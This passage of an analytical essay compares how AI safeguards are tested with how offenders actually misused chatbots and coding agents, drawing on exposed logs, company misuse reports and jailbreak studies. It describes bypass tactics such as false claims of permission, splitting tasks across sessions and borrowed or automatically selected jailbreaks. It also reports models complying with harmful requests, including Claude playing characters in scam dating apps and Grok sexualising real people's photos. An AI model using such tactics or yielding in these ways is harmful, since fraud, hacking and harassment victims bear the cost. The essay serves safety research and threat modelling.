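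A program that works through a fixed list of requests doesn't capture how real offenders pursue a purpose. They may settle for a partial answer, change the plan or get the missing piece somewhere else. They may also need less ingenuity than the programs use. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), hackers often overcame a refusal simply by claiming they had permission to do the work.

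*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that models now routinely write the attacks and decide which ones succeeded. An attacker that tries to raise its score will exploit the judge's mistakes as readily as the target's weaknesses. In Franco's study, the panel rejected about 84% of the apparent successes from iterative refinement against Opus 4.8. Missed successes are harder to detect, because the panel never saw replies that the first judge had marked as failures. Some replies open with a refusal and then supply the forbidden content, so a judge that reads only the opening will miss them.

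Offenders have less need for a good automated judge because they can read the replies themselves and keep the useful one. When Panfilov and colleagues changed the judge inside the attack loop, the chance that at least one of 25 attempts would work hardly changed. A better judge mainly helped pick out the best attempt.

Most of these tests, like most tests with human attackers, leave out account bans. An ordinary customer could hardly make hundreds of thousands of hostile attempts, as Franco's software did, before being banned, so the measured success rates may be too high for someone who runs the same program on a live service. Bans would protect less against an attacker with a single goal who develops an attack on a private copy of an open-weight model and then tries it on the commercial one. If a search succeeded at its first step, the company would also have little suspicious activity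 to act on before the model gave the harmful answer.

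## The case for studying recorded misuse

Every test depends on a guess about the offender. GAO's investigators assumed someone patient enough to keep trying for up to 24 working hours, and Anthropic, in its first bounty, assumed someone who wanted detailed answers to ten questions about weapons. People who study recorded misuse prefer to start with someone who meant to do harm. From a log, they can see what that person wanted, how the model responded and what the person did after a refusal. Most tests also leave out the bans, bills and risk of arrest that real offenders face.

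Records can also show that a test measures the wrong thing. If offenders mostly ask for things that look innocent, a test of openly harmful requests will miss most misuse, however skilled the testers are.

*Generative AI Misuse*, an early review of this kind published in 2024 by Marchal and colleagues at Google, collected about 200 media reports of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024. Most cases relied on features anyone could use and took little technical skill, and offenders often faked the likeness of a real person. News reports are more likely to cover harm the public can see, such as a fake video. The review also came before the coding agents that appear in many of the 2026 records.

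### Logs from careless offenders

Coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf, log what the user types. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published an analysis of such logs from offenders' machines, covering several products including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Nick Biasini, a technical leader in the group, told Axios that the offenders had exposed the files online through their own security mistakes. The evidence therefore didn't depend on an AI company choosing to look for misuse or disclose it.

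The researchers describe three kinds of activity. Some people had AI write malicious software, others used it to run fraud and similar crimes on a larger scale, and the rest looked for faults in other people's systems, which can be lawful. One user had listed the sites that a bounty programme allowed outsiders to test, and the researchers judged this person legitimate. Another described the work as a hacking competition while the AI looked for ways to watch live camera feeds without an account. It found recordings almost a day long. Investigators still have to infer a user's intent from the logged text.

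### A claim of permission was often enough

Cisco Talos found that most of the time the user claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Some users said they owned the target, and others called the work a competition or a bounty. A few stored a general claim of permission where the model would read it in every session, or divided a project into pieces that looked harmless separately. Cisco Talos found no sophisticated evasion, such as hiding a request in code.

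One operator planned to email tens of millions of addresses to find out which were still in use. The model at first called the plan close to phishing, because people on the list had never signed up for the service named in the emails. When the operator said the addresses belonged to the service's former users, the model dropped its objection and made up an explanation for file names that suggested otherwise.

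These offenders behaved much like the novices in *Don't Listen To Me*, who made up reasons for GPT-3.5 to help them. A false claim of permission is hard to block because security professionals make the same claim truthfully, as Biasini acknowledged. A model that sees only the conversation can't tell the false claims from the true ones. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic now sends some riskier security work through a programme that verifies defenders.

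Cisco Talos concludes that the safeguards "did not provide much protection", but its cases include a fair number of refusals. One model told a would-be bounty hunter that testing a company's systems without authorisation was illegal, and asked for proof of permission. A Portuguese speaker's assistant refused to run an exploit against a live website or build a form for stealing passwords. In other conversations, the same person got help with password attacks by briefly claiming ownership. One of this person's attacks tried about 1.9 million passwords, and none worked.

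The researchers don't say how many logs or offenders they studied, or what share of harmful requests the models refused. "Most of the time" could therefore mean 60% of cases or 95%. The logs are strong evidence that simple claims can work on several companies' products, but they don't provide a success rate to compare with those from contests or automated tests.

### How much prior skill mattered

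One user in the logs knew little about programming and wanted a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a target with traffic from many machines. The user claimed to be testing the defences of a home network, and the model built the tool. The model began to object when large numbers of Android televisions connected, but by then the user had a basic version. The user couldn't repair the tool alone, so every repair took another argument with the model.

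Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reported that this person eventually controlled nearly 2,000 televisions. According to Cisco Talos, the operator seemed to control them already. If so, the AI provided software for an existing network of hijacked devices, which is a smaller contribution than helping to create one.

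The operators of Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into computer systems, got much more out of AI. They divided each intrusion among more than a dozen specialised agents, so no agent had the whole plan. The toolkit could go from gathering information about a victim to securing lasting access without human action. It broke into a series of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia, and the researchers found little or no sign that the AI refused to help.

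The two cases support Cisco Talos's view that prior skill largely determines what people achieve with AI. They don't isolate the effect of skill, since the Hephaestus operators also paid for services such as databases of leaked information. The relevant skill isn't always programming. A French-speaking operator with modest coding ability but more experience of running intrusions used AI to turn published research on a software flaw into a system for stealing passwords and keys. The target list had 9,180 machines, and the stolen files appear to come from 54 of them.

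Guru and colleagues found that skill and danger were only weakly related among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, with technical skill as one component. The correlation between skill and the other components combined was 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

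This result is compatible with the logs because the risk score includes the offender's intent and the harm that could have followed, while the log researchers looked at how well the finished tools worked. An unskilled person can ask for something very dangerous and get a poor version of it. Claude graded each person's skill from their messages and use of tools, and errors in those grades would probably weaken the correlation. The sample also includes only people who had done enough to get banned, which may hide differences between skilled and unskilled people in general.

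Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) makes the stronger claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its examples only partly support this. A lone French-speaking hacktivist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. But the same person had built a tool to search for exposed access keys and had exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software for running websites. Claude helped with the exploit, so it is unclear how much the hacktivist could have done alone. The case better supports the claim that one person can now do a team's work than the claim that the person needs no skill.

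### What company reports count and leave out

AI companies can see conversations that outsiders can't, and they publish selected cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says the company finds suspicious activity through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Its September report covers seven kinds of harm, from fraud to weapons development. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for the report and warns that they aren't typical misuse.

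OpenAI also publishes case studies. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes ten, including a probable job scam from Cambodia and comment spam apparently from the Philippines. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds that offenders typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. A chat log may therefore contain only a small part of the crime.

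A focus on new developments can mislead. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a new phase in which offenders were using malware that called on AI while it ran. The May 2026 edition notes that offenders most often use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. Both statements can be true, but a reader who saw only the first would have a poor idea of what most offenders do.

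| Source | Evidence | What it reports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | Logs that offenders exposed by mistake | Individual cases | The number of logs and offenders; people who left no logs |
| Guru and colleagues | 832 banned accounts | Attack techniques and risk scores | Banned accounts with too little detail; undetected misuse |
| Anthropic | Investigations from December 2025 to August 2026 | Notable and novel cases | Typical misuse |
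| OpenAI | Investigations of misuse of its models | Case studies | The total amount of misuse |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Work for hacked organisations, activity on Gemini, its own research | Trends and examples | How common each kind of misuse is |

Guru and colleagues come closest to measuring how common different activities are. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it to move through a network they had already entered. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the percentages may not hold for all the accounts Anthropic banned.

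A company also can't see what offenders do with a rival's model. Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals preparing to use a previously unknown software flaw that let them bypass a second login check. Their code contained long explanatory notes and an invented severity score, so Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped write it. Google doesn't believe the model was Gemini, and if it wasn't, Gemini's logs would contain no record of this misuse.

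### Misuse without a jailbreak

Many recorded offenders asked for work that models do for millions of other people. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* announced bans on Russian and Iranian accounts. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russians ran a false research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know who was in charge. They used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. But they mostly used it to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

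The Iranians invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, including republished ones, under the journalists' names in about a dozen outlets. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft pitches to editors. A request to improve an article looks the same whether or not the journalist exists, so testing which requests a model refuses would hardly detect this kind of misuse. OpenAI's ban on access from Russia was a more relevant safeguard, but the Russian users got round it with VPNs, which hide a user's location.

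Some of the Russian claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials, while the Iranians' social media comments attracted little attention. NPR reports that the operatives used ChatGPT to write internal reports describing their successes. They had an obvious reason to exaggerate to their bosses, so OpenAI's own investigation of the results is more useful. OpenAI found that false stories in established media reached more people than campaigns built on fake accounts. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying that the operations closely resembled those from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

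In one fraud case, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played most of the people. Anthropic found over 4,700 of these characters, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation showed that users were being deceived or charged. In a few sampled cases, Claude's reasoning mentioned the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

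Around January 2026, users of the social network X asked the chatbot Grok to sexualise photographs of real women and, in some cases, children. Many asked publicly and in plain words, and Grok often complied. Its developer later restricted the feature. How long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak is irrelevant when a product grants the harmful request directly. This misuse was also unusually easy to record because the results appeared on a public network, whereas people who make such images privately leave much less evidence.

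Criminal investigations sometimes uncover conversations that no company had reported. In January 2025, police in Las Vegas said that a soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. OpenAI said the chatbot had provided publicly available information and warned against illegal activity. Such a case leaves little doubt that the user intended harm, but it doesn't show that the chatbot made the attack easier to carry out.

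### What refusals, blocks and bans achieved

Company reports can show what happened after a safeguard worked. In one case from Anthropic, Claude refused to prepare a report for a Chinese security service that monitors citizens who complain about officials. The user tried again, and Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control. Users can often describe the software they want without mentioning its victims. In another case, Claude refused explicit requests from Iranian security units for profiling and propaganda but built many of their surveillance tools.

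Anthropic's biological safeguards had more effect. The September report describes five research projects that could have peaceful or military uses, and it doesn't allege that the scientists intended harm. In one case, a classifier blocked every exchange about a plan to alter a virus in ways that might help it spread. In another, a bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with weaker models that had lighter safeguards. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design.

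In the other three cases, the classifiers interfered little. One user got a complete draft grant application for poxvirus research from Claude Opus 5 in about an hour. The application focused on weakening a virus, and the classifiers allowed it. Two toxin projects also went largely unimpeded because Anthropic had designed the classifiers mainly to keep novices away from known weapons. These results are consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's finding that protection varies greatly by subject, and suggest it also varies within biology. But Anthropic chose the cases and judged its own safeguards.

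The reports also contain rare evidence about how well bans work. The blocked virus project reached Claude through a platform that gave researchers access from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. After Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, the operator regained access within days. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely on access keys stolen from legitimate customers, so banning the account in use would have cut off a victim. Another ban came after a consultant had used Claude to help build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. The ban stopped further help with the design, but the system already ran on its own computers with other models.

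These examples probably make bans look weaker than they are, because an offender who returns after a ban can become a case study, while one who gives up leaves nothing more to investigate. To estimate how well bans work, a company would have to follow everyone it bans, including those who never come back.

### Who leaves a record

Exposed logs may lack sophisticated evasion partly because offenders who use it are less likely to leave their logs exposed. Suppose 1,000 offenders rely on simple claims and 100 use sophisticated evasion. If 5% of the simple group leave their logs exposed but only 1% of the sophisticated group do, researchers will find 50 simple cases and one sophisticated case. The ratio of simple to sophisticated offenders would then appear to be 50 to 1, when it is actually 10 to 1.

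This can't be the whole explanation, because the Hephaestus operators were skilled and still left evidence. Offenders also have no reason to use a complicated method when a simple claim works. Other sources with different blind spots report similar behaviour. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw state-backed hackers tell Gemini to act as a security expert, and Anthropic saw Chinese operators ask Claude to play a government analyst. Because these sources agree, it is fairly safe to conclude that simple pretexts are common. It is unknown how rare sophisticated evasion is, since a method that gets past the model's safeguards may also get past the company's detectors.

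Failed attempts are harder to find than successful ones. Someone who gives up after a refusal never builds the server where a researcher might later find a log. Exposed logs may therefore make safeguards look weaker than they are. Companies could correct this by counting the requests they block, but their published reports concentrate on investigated cases. Nobody outside the companies knows how many people tried or how many gave up.

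The logs also come from coding tools, so they contain a lot of hacking and very little harassment or stalking. In one case, an operator secretly used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, with up to 582 machines connected at once. The operator used AI throughout their other work, but none of the recovered conversations linked it to the creation of the mining software, so the logs didn't show that AI had contributed to the main crime.

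Commercial interests also affect the reports. Cisco sells AI security tools, and evidence that built-in safeguards fail helps sell them. Biasini's advice to readers of Axios was "Don't trust model guardrails". AI companies benefit from reporting cases that end with a ban, because these make them look watchful. Neither interest makes the individual cases false, and a vendor and a developer with different incentives both report that offenders got past refusals with little effort. There is more reason to doubt the reports' general claims when they give no counts.

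### Why the records contain no catastrophe

In its September report, which covers activity from December to August, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. It notes that these models have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well have helped, but Fable 5 came out only in June 2026 and was then unavailable for more than two weeks. Offenders therefore had much less time to misuse it than the older models, and investigators had less time to notice.

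The same difficulty arises with catastrophic misuse. None of these records describes a mass-casualty attack that AI made possible. This could mean that safeguards work, that very few people try, or that other barriers stop those who do. An attempt might also have failed without anyone learning that AI was involved.

A lack of catastrophes is weak evidence for any one of these explanations because catastrophes would be rare in any case. Suppose ten people a year seriously try to carry out a catastrophic attack with help from AI. If safeguards keep each person's chance of success at 1%, there is about a 90% chance of a year without a successful attack. If the safeguards are useless and each person's chance is 3%, there is still about a 74% chance. One year without a successful attack would therefore barely help us distinguish the two cases, even though each attempt is three times as likely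 to succeed in the second.

Some evidence favours the other explanations. Biological attacks by individuals and small groups were already very rare before chatbots existed, so chatbot safeguards can't be the main reason for that earlier rarity. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Open-weight models have weaker safeguards and have been available for years, and these records contain no catastrophe attributed to them either. However, those models have usually been less capable than the best commercial ones.

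The evidence that few people try is weaker. Anthropic recently reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 separate biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is some evidence about state laboratories but almost none about lone terrorists, who would not appear in such a search.

The scarcity of serious harm on record makes it unlikely that many capable people are trying while safeguards rarely stop them and nothing else gets in their way. To tell which of the remaining explanations is right, investigators would need to know what people do after a safeguard blocks them. The bird flu researcher worked with less capable models. The operator of the platform behind the blocked virus project changed its software to send sensitive requests to a competitor's model, where Anthropic could no longer see the answers.

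## Which attackers a safeguard has to stop

Many people recorded misusing AI got its help by falsely claiming to have permission, while expert red teams spend hours inventing new attacks. A developer with limited time has to decide which of these attackers to prepare for. Researchers were arguing about that choice before chatbots became popular.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticised work on fooling image-recognition software. Many papers assumed an attacker who could make only tiny changes to a picture. A common example was a stop sign altered to confuse a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that knocking the sign over is easier, takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works. They wanted researchers to start from a real product and ask what a motivated attacker would do to it.

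Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) say in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics against systems built on machine learning, and that security staff have therefore given low priority to defences against sophisticated attacks. The paper calls for threat models based on what an attack costs the attacker. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, found that researchers often assume attackers have information they would rarely have in practice, but that the threat model behind each of the six most studied attacks applies to some systems in use.

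Most of this work concerns systems other than chatbots, and the stop sign is an imperfect comparison for jailbreaks. Altering the sign takes much more expertise than knocking it over, but crude and clever jailbreaks can both consist of ordinary sentences. A person who starts with crude jailbreaks can gradually learn clever ones.

### What an attacker has to work with

An attacker who is skilled at the crime may know nothing about jailbreaking but can make up for that by using other people's methods. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a jailbreak the full discoverability score if it is already public and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a similar measure of how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak.

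Patience, money and fear of detection limit how long an attacker can keep trying. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives every attack in its comparison the same limited number of queries, because queries cost money and repeated suspicious queries may attract attention.

Attackers also have alternatives, such as a search engine, an accomplice or another model. Someone with a good alternative may abandon a well-defended chatbot after one refusal, so a safeguard may block an attacker without preventing any harm.

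### Harassment and sexual images

Someone who wants to humiliate a former partner or classmate with a fake picture needs little expertise, because anyone can see whether the picture looks convincing. Many Grok users who sexualised photographs of real people simply asked Grok to do it, and did so in public, so fear of detection evidently did little to restrain them.

Ordinary users resemble this offender most closely. A useful test would let them ask plainly, rephrase their requests and try again the next day, since some harassers persist for months. An expert's search for a universal jailbreak is a poor model of this behavior because the offender may want only one picture.

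Gilmer and colleagues describe a related attacker, who tries to get a compromising picture past a social network's filter. The victim has to remain recognisable, but the attacker doesn't mind if the picture looks obviously altered. A test that allowed only subtle alterations would not cover this attacker.

In the experiments with real novices, participants asked for fake news or biased text, not pictures of a real victim, so evidence about this harm comes mostly from incidents like the one involving Grok.

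### One person planning violence

A lone attacker may have no technical skill but a strong motive and weeks to prepare. The suspect in a shooting at Florida State University allegedly discussed plans for an attack with ChatGPT beforehand, according to a Politico article in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026). Even someone who expects to die in an attack, and so has no reason to fear a later arrest, has reason to fear that the company will alert the police before the attack.

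GAO's investigators and the researchers who posed as teenagers for the Center for Countering Digital Hate resemble this offender in what they asked for and in their use of ordinary conversation, but they differ in state of mind. A tester follows a scenario, whereas a distressed person might reveal the plan in the first message or only after weeks of talk about other things. Programs that send unconnected requests from a list are a poor match, and so are experts looking for a universal jailbreak, because a lone attacker may need only a few answers.

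### Cybercrime

Cybercriminals range from beginners to professionals, so no single kind of tester can represent them. They can also repeat a profitable crime many times, which makes a good method worth buying. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute took seven hours to find a jailbreak for one system. At $100 an hour, that work would cost $700, or $7 each if 100 criminals shared the cost.

Crowd testers probably match the middle of this range most closely, because they have mixed skills, work for money and copy one another. Expert red teams resemble the professionals. The offenders in the Cisco Talos logs, who mostly claimed to have permission, behaved more like ordinary users with some knowledge of computers.

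Because people can falsely claim to have permission, a developer can give such claims less weight. Anthropic designed Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block penetration testing, in which specialists break into a client's systems with the client's consent. It plans to keep blocking this work until it has better ways to restrict access to people it knows to be legitimate. These classifiers don't cover fraud and scams, although separate classifiers block some of the activities they leave out. An expert's failure to get malicious software from Fable 5 is not evidence that a scammer would fail to get a convincing letter.

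### Biological weapons

Very few people try to build a biological weapon, but one success could kill many people. The work takes months and requires many correct answers. The attacker therefore needs patience, some money, and either scientific training or a model that can substitute for it.

An expert red team that includes biologists best matches an organised group. To realistically represent the lone novice in the safety case of Clymer and colleagues, a tester would need to try to get past the safeguard both with and without a jailbreak supplied by someone more skilled. Casual users who give up after a few refusals represent neither attacker well.

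*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that some former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram said clearly that they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Being willing to use such weapons is far from being able to, but these people had an organisation that could supply money and training.

The matches in this table are judgements, since nobody has measured how closely testers resemble offenders.

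| Harm | Skill and borrowed methods | Patience, money and fear | Alternatives | Closest testers | Poor matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and sexual images | Little need for either | Impulsive or persistent; little money; often little fear | Editing software, image models without safeguards | Ordinary users | Experts seeking universal jailbreaks |
| Violence by one person | Little skill; may copy a trick | Hours to weeks; little money; fears discovery before the attack | Search engines, open-weight models | Ordinary users; investigators posing as them | Experts seeking universal jailbreaks; programs that send unconnected requests |
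| Cybercrime | From none to professional; may buy methods | Will spend time and money if the crime pays; can often open new accounts | Older hacking tools, many other models | Crowd testers; expert red teams and automated attacks for the professionals | Casual users who stop after one refusal |
| Biological weapons | Needs science or help with it; may borrow a jailbreak | Months of work; some money; strong reason to avoid detection | Few for a novice, more for a scientist | Expert red teams with biologists; novices with a borrowed jailbreak | Casual users; crowds that can't judge the answers |

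### How far jailbreaks travel

If expert methods soon reach everyone, an offender's own skill hardly matters, and expert red teams are the right testers for all four harms. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the best historical evidence on whether they do. It collected 1,405 jailbreaks that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, drawing on Reddit, the chat service Discord, websites that collect prompts, and public datasets.

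Most of the people sharing jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared one, 632 did so only once, and 28 kept refining and sharing them for more than 100 days. The most prolific account shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days.

Shen and colleagues grouped similar jailbreaks into 131 families. About nine in ten families were small, involving two accounts and lasting 42 days on average. The larger families involved an average of 24 accounts and lasted an average of 208 days. They probably spread more widely because their jailbreaks worked.

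New families appeared on websites an average of 23 days after they appeared on Reddit or Discord. One family took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit because its users had asked one another not to post it publicly, to avoid detection. In 2023, a public method could spread within weeks, but people could also keep a method fairly private for months.

These figures describe methods that people chose to share, mostly with other enthusiasts. A professional red team normally reports the methods it finds to the developer, so they may never reach offenders unless somebody publishes or rediscovers them.

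Reddit banned its ChatGPT jailbreak forum, which had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it, in December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025). In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens describes activity from July 2025 to July 2026 on hacking forums, the code-sharing site GitHub and the messaging service Telegram, and in direct messages. This confirms that private channels exist, but without comparable figures for earlier years it can't establish that jailbreak sharing has moved to them. One forum post was still advertising a jailbreak from 2023, so a method's continued circulation is weak evidence that it still works.

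Attackers can also learn methods through personal instruction, without having to find a forum or invent anything. Antonia Jülich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, Islamic State has reportedly taught jailbreaking since 2023 and trained Boko Haram commanders. One former member told Jülich that foreign trainers had gathered senior people in a room and demonstrated AI on a projector, as quoted in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*.

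The interviews are good evidence that organised groups pass on such skills, but weaker evidence about the results. Former members described more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks, but HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* notes that the study did not measure how much AI contributed.

Conventional hacking offers a partial comparison. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that many cyberattacks begin only after researchers publish working code that exploits a flaw, which suggests that many criminals wait for somebody else's method. But *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cautions that the link is loose, since attackers leave much of the published code unused and many attacks rely on unpublished code.

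### How quickly developers repair them

A jailbreak that takes a month to spread will help few people if the developer blocks it in a week. Shen and colleagues tested the larger families of jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. By then, one highly effective jailbreak had been online for more than 240 days.

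After the November repair, the model seems to have recognised the jailbreaks' wording rather than the harmful requests. It refused even simple arithmetic when the prompt included a known jailbreak. Without a jailbreak, it answered 41.6% of the test questions, many of which concerned subjects such as political campaigning and legal advice. Adding an old jailbreak made an answer much less likely. However, light rewording raised the jailbreaks' average success rate to as much as 38.8%, so anyone willing to edit an old jailbreak could recover part of its effect.

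Newer models resist old methods better. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, describes tests by 0DIN, a company that pays people for reports of jailbreaks. Of the jailbreaks in its catalogue, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before 0DIN finished. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or say how dangerous the resulting answers were, and 0DIN sells a tool for running such tests. The fall from 130 to 91 is still useful evidence that developers fix old weaknesses, and that many survive into the next model.

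A developer under pressure can fix a bypass quickly. The US government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 because of the bypass Amazon's researchers found. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The 99% applies to the reported technique, not to every variation on it. This repair was probably faster than usual, because few jailbreaks prompt a government to intervene.

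Many jailbreak reports may never reach anyone who can act on them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google has said that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

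They want an independent organisation to publish how long each developer takes to fix reported jailbreaks. Without such figures, nobody can compare, across the industry, how fast jailbreaks are fixed with how fast they spread. Research by one of the pair suggests that fixes are incomplete. It found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

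Expert methods therefore do not always reach everyone soon, but simple, effective ones can reach people who look for them or have a teacher, until a developer blocks them. This makes borrowed jailbreaks a serious concern in cases of organised crime and terrorism. They are less relevant to a person who acts on impulse and never looks for one.

### Software for the "average Jane"

An attacker who can't tell which public jailbreaks still work could let software choose. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea. "Jane" is an imaginary attacker without expertise who has 70 known jailbreaks and doesn't know which to use. A program learns by trial and error which ones work on a particular model. The researchers also had language models reword some plain requests in more technical terms, since an unskilled person might not know the right vocabulary.

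The program practised on about 9,000 harmful requests, and the researchers then measured its success on 1,239 others. The targets were 15 open-weight models, and another language model judged the answers. Without any jailbreak, the targets gave harmful answers to about 44% of the requests on average. One of the best single jailbreaks raised this to 73%. When the program could try five jailbreaks per request, its best version succeeded on 97%.

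Technical wording helped even without a jailbreak. The targets answered 50% of the technical requests and 39% of the simple ones. The gap may be partly because the requests in the two sets were for different things.

The 97% figure is a poor guide to what Jane could do with a commercial chatbot, where monitoring and bans would hinder her. She could avoid some of this by having the program practise on a private model first. In a small test on Grok, this approach succeeded 21% of the time, though the rate varied considerably with the settings and the time of day.

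No untrained person took part in the attacks, so the study measures what the software can do, not whether a novice would find it, get it running and recognise a correct answer. The researchers have published their code, however, so a novice would not have to write it. If somebody turned it into a simple app, the gap between a novice and a moderately skilled attacker would narrow.

### When an offender can use another model

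An offender who meets a refusal can also turn to a different model. In April 2026, a research centre of the US Department of Homeland Security demonstrated this to members of Congress. Its researchers had asked two models for a plan to attack a public celebration in Washington. The model with safeguards refused, while the one with its refusal mechanism disabled gave step-by-step instructions. The demonstration showed that such a model will comply, but it did not show that the plan would work.

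This substitution weakens a safeguard more when more offenders switch and when the other model works better for them. Suppose 1,000 people would succeed at a harmful task using a commercial model without safeguards, and adding safeguards stops 900 of them. If 20% of those 900 switch to an open-weight model that works half the time, another 90 succeed, for a total of 190. If 80% switch and the open-weight model works 90% of the time, another 648 succeed, for a total of 748.

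If the company improves its safeguards so that they stop 990 people, the total falls from 190 to 109 in the first case (81 fewer successes) and from 748 to about 723 in the second (about 25 fewer). Both cases are invented, but the first could describe impulsive harassers and the second experienced cybercriminals. The same improvement in a test score could prevent more than three times as much harm in one group as in the other.

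A strong safeguard on one system therefore matters less when other models can perform the same task and the attacker knows how to obtain one. In the case of the Amazon report, Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Blocking that task on Fable 5 alone would hardly have hindered a determined attacker. Safeguards matter far more for abilities that only the strongest models have.

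Even then, a safeguard's benefit may be temporary. If open-weight models gain a dangerous ability a year after a commercial model does, the commercial model's safeguards can keep that ability from offenders for about a year at most. Governments could use that year to prepare, for instance by tightening checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

Delay helps most when something changes while the attacker is waiting. The attacker's anger may pass, the event they wanted to target may end, or the police may receive a warning. In cybersecurity, a software company may fix the flaw. *SoK* (2026) examined 1,417 security advisories and found that the median repair time was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. A safeguard that delays an attacker by seven hours would rarely give a company enough time to fix the flaw, but a four-month delay often would.

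Delay helps much less against someone who has no deadline and can work unobserved. A patient group that wants to develop a weapon could keep trying new jailbreaks and, if none worked, wait for a better open-weight model.

### Whether to plan for better attackers

Researchers who test against unusually strong attackers reply to Gilmer and colleagues that plausible attackers get better over time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) tested nine published defences for image-recognition systems and got past seven with new techniques. It concludes that a defence has to withstand both existing attacks and ones that people may develop later.

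The expert team that Davies describes has improved in this way, but the evidence about offenders is mixed. Cisco Talos found them relying on simple claims in 2026, as Apruzzese and colleagues would expect. But Stevens saw some people move from fixed prompts to automated retries and tests on several models, and jihadist groups have organised training. Simple claims may persist only because they still work. If developers learn to block these claims, some offenders will give up and others will learn better methods.

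*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computing an attack needs and argues that developers should try to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, rather than impossible. On the models it tested, the computing needed varied by up to about five times between kinds of harm. However, computing is only part of what an attack requires. A persuasive lie takes almost none, and someone else has already done the work of finding a borrowed jailbreak.

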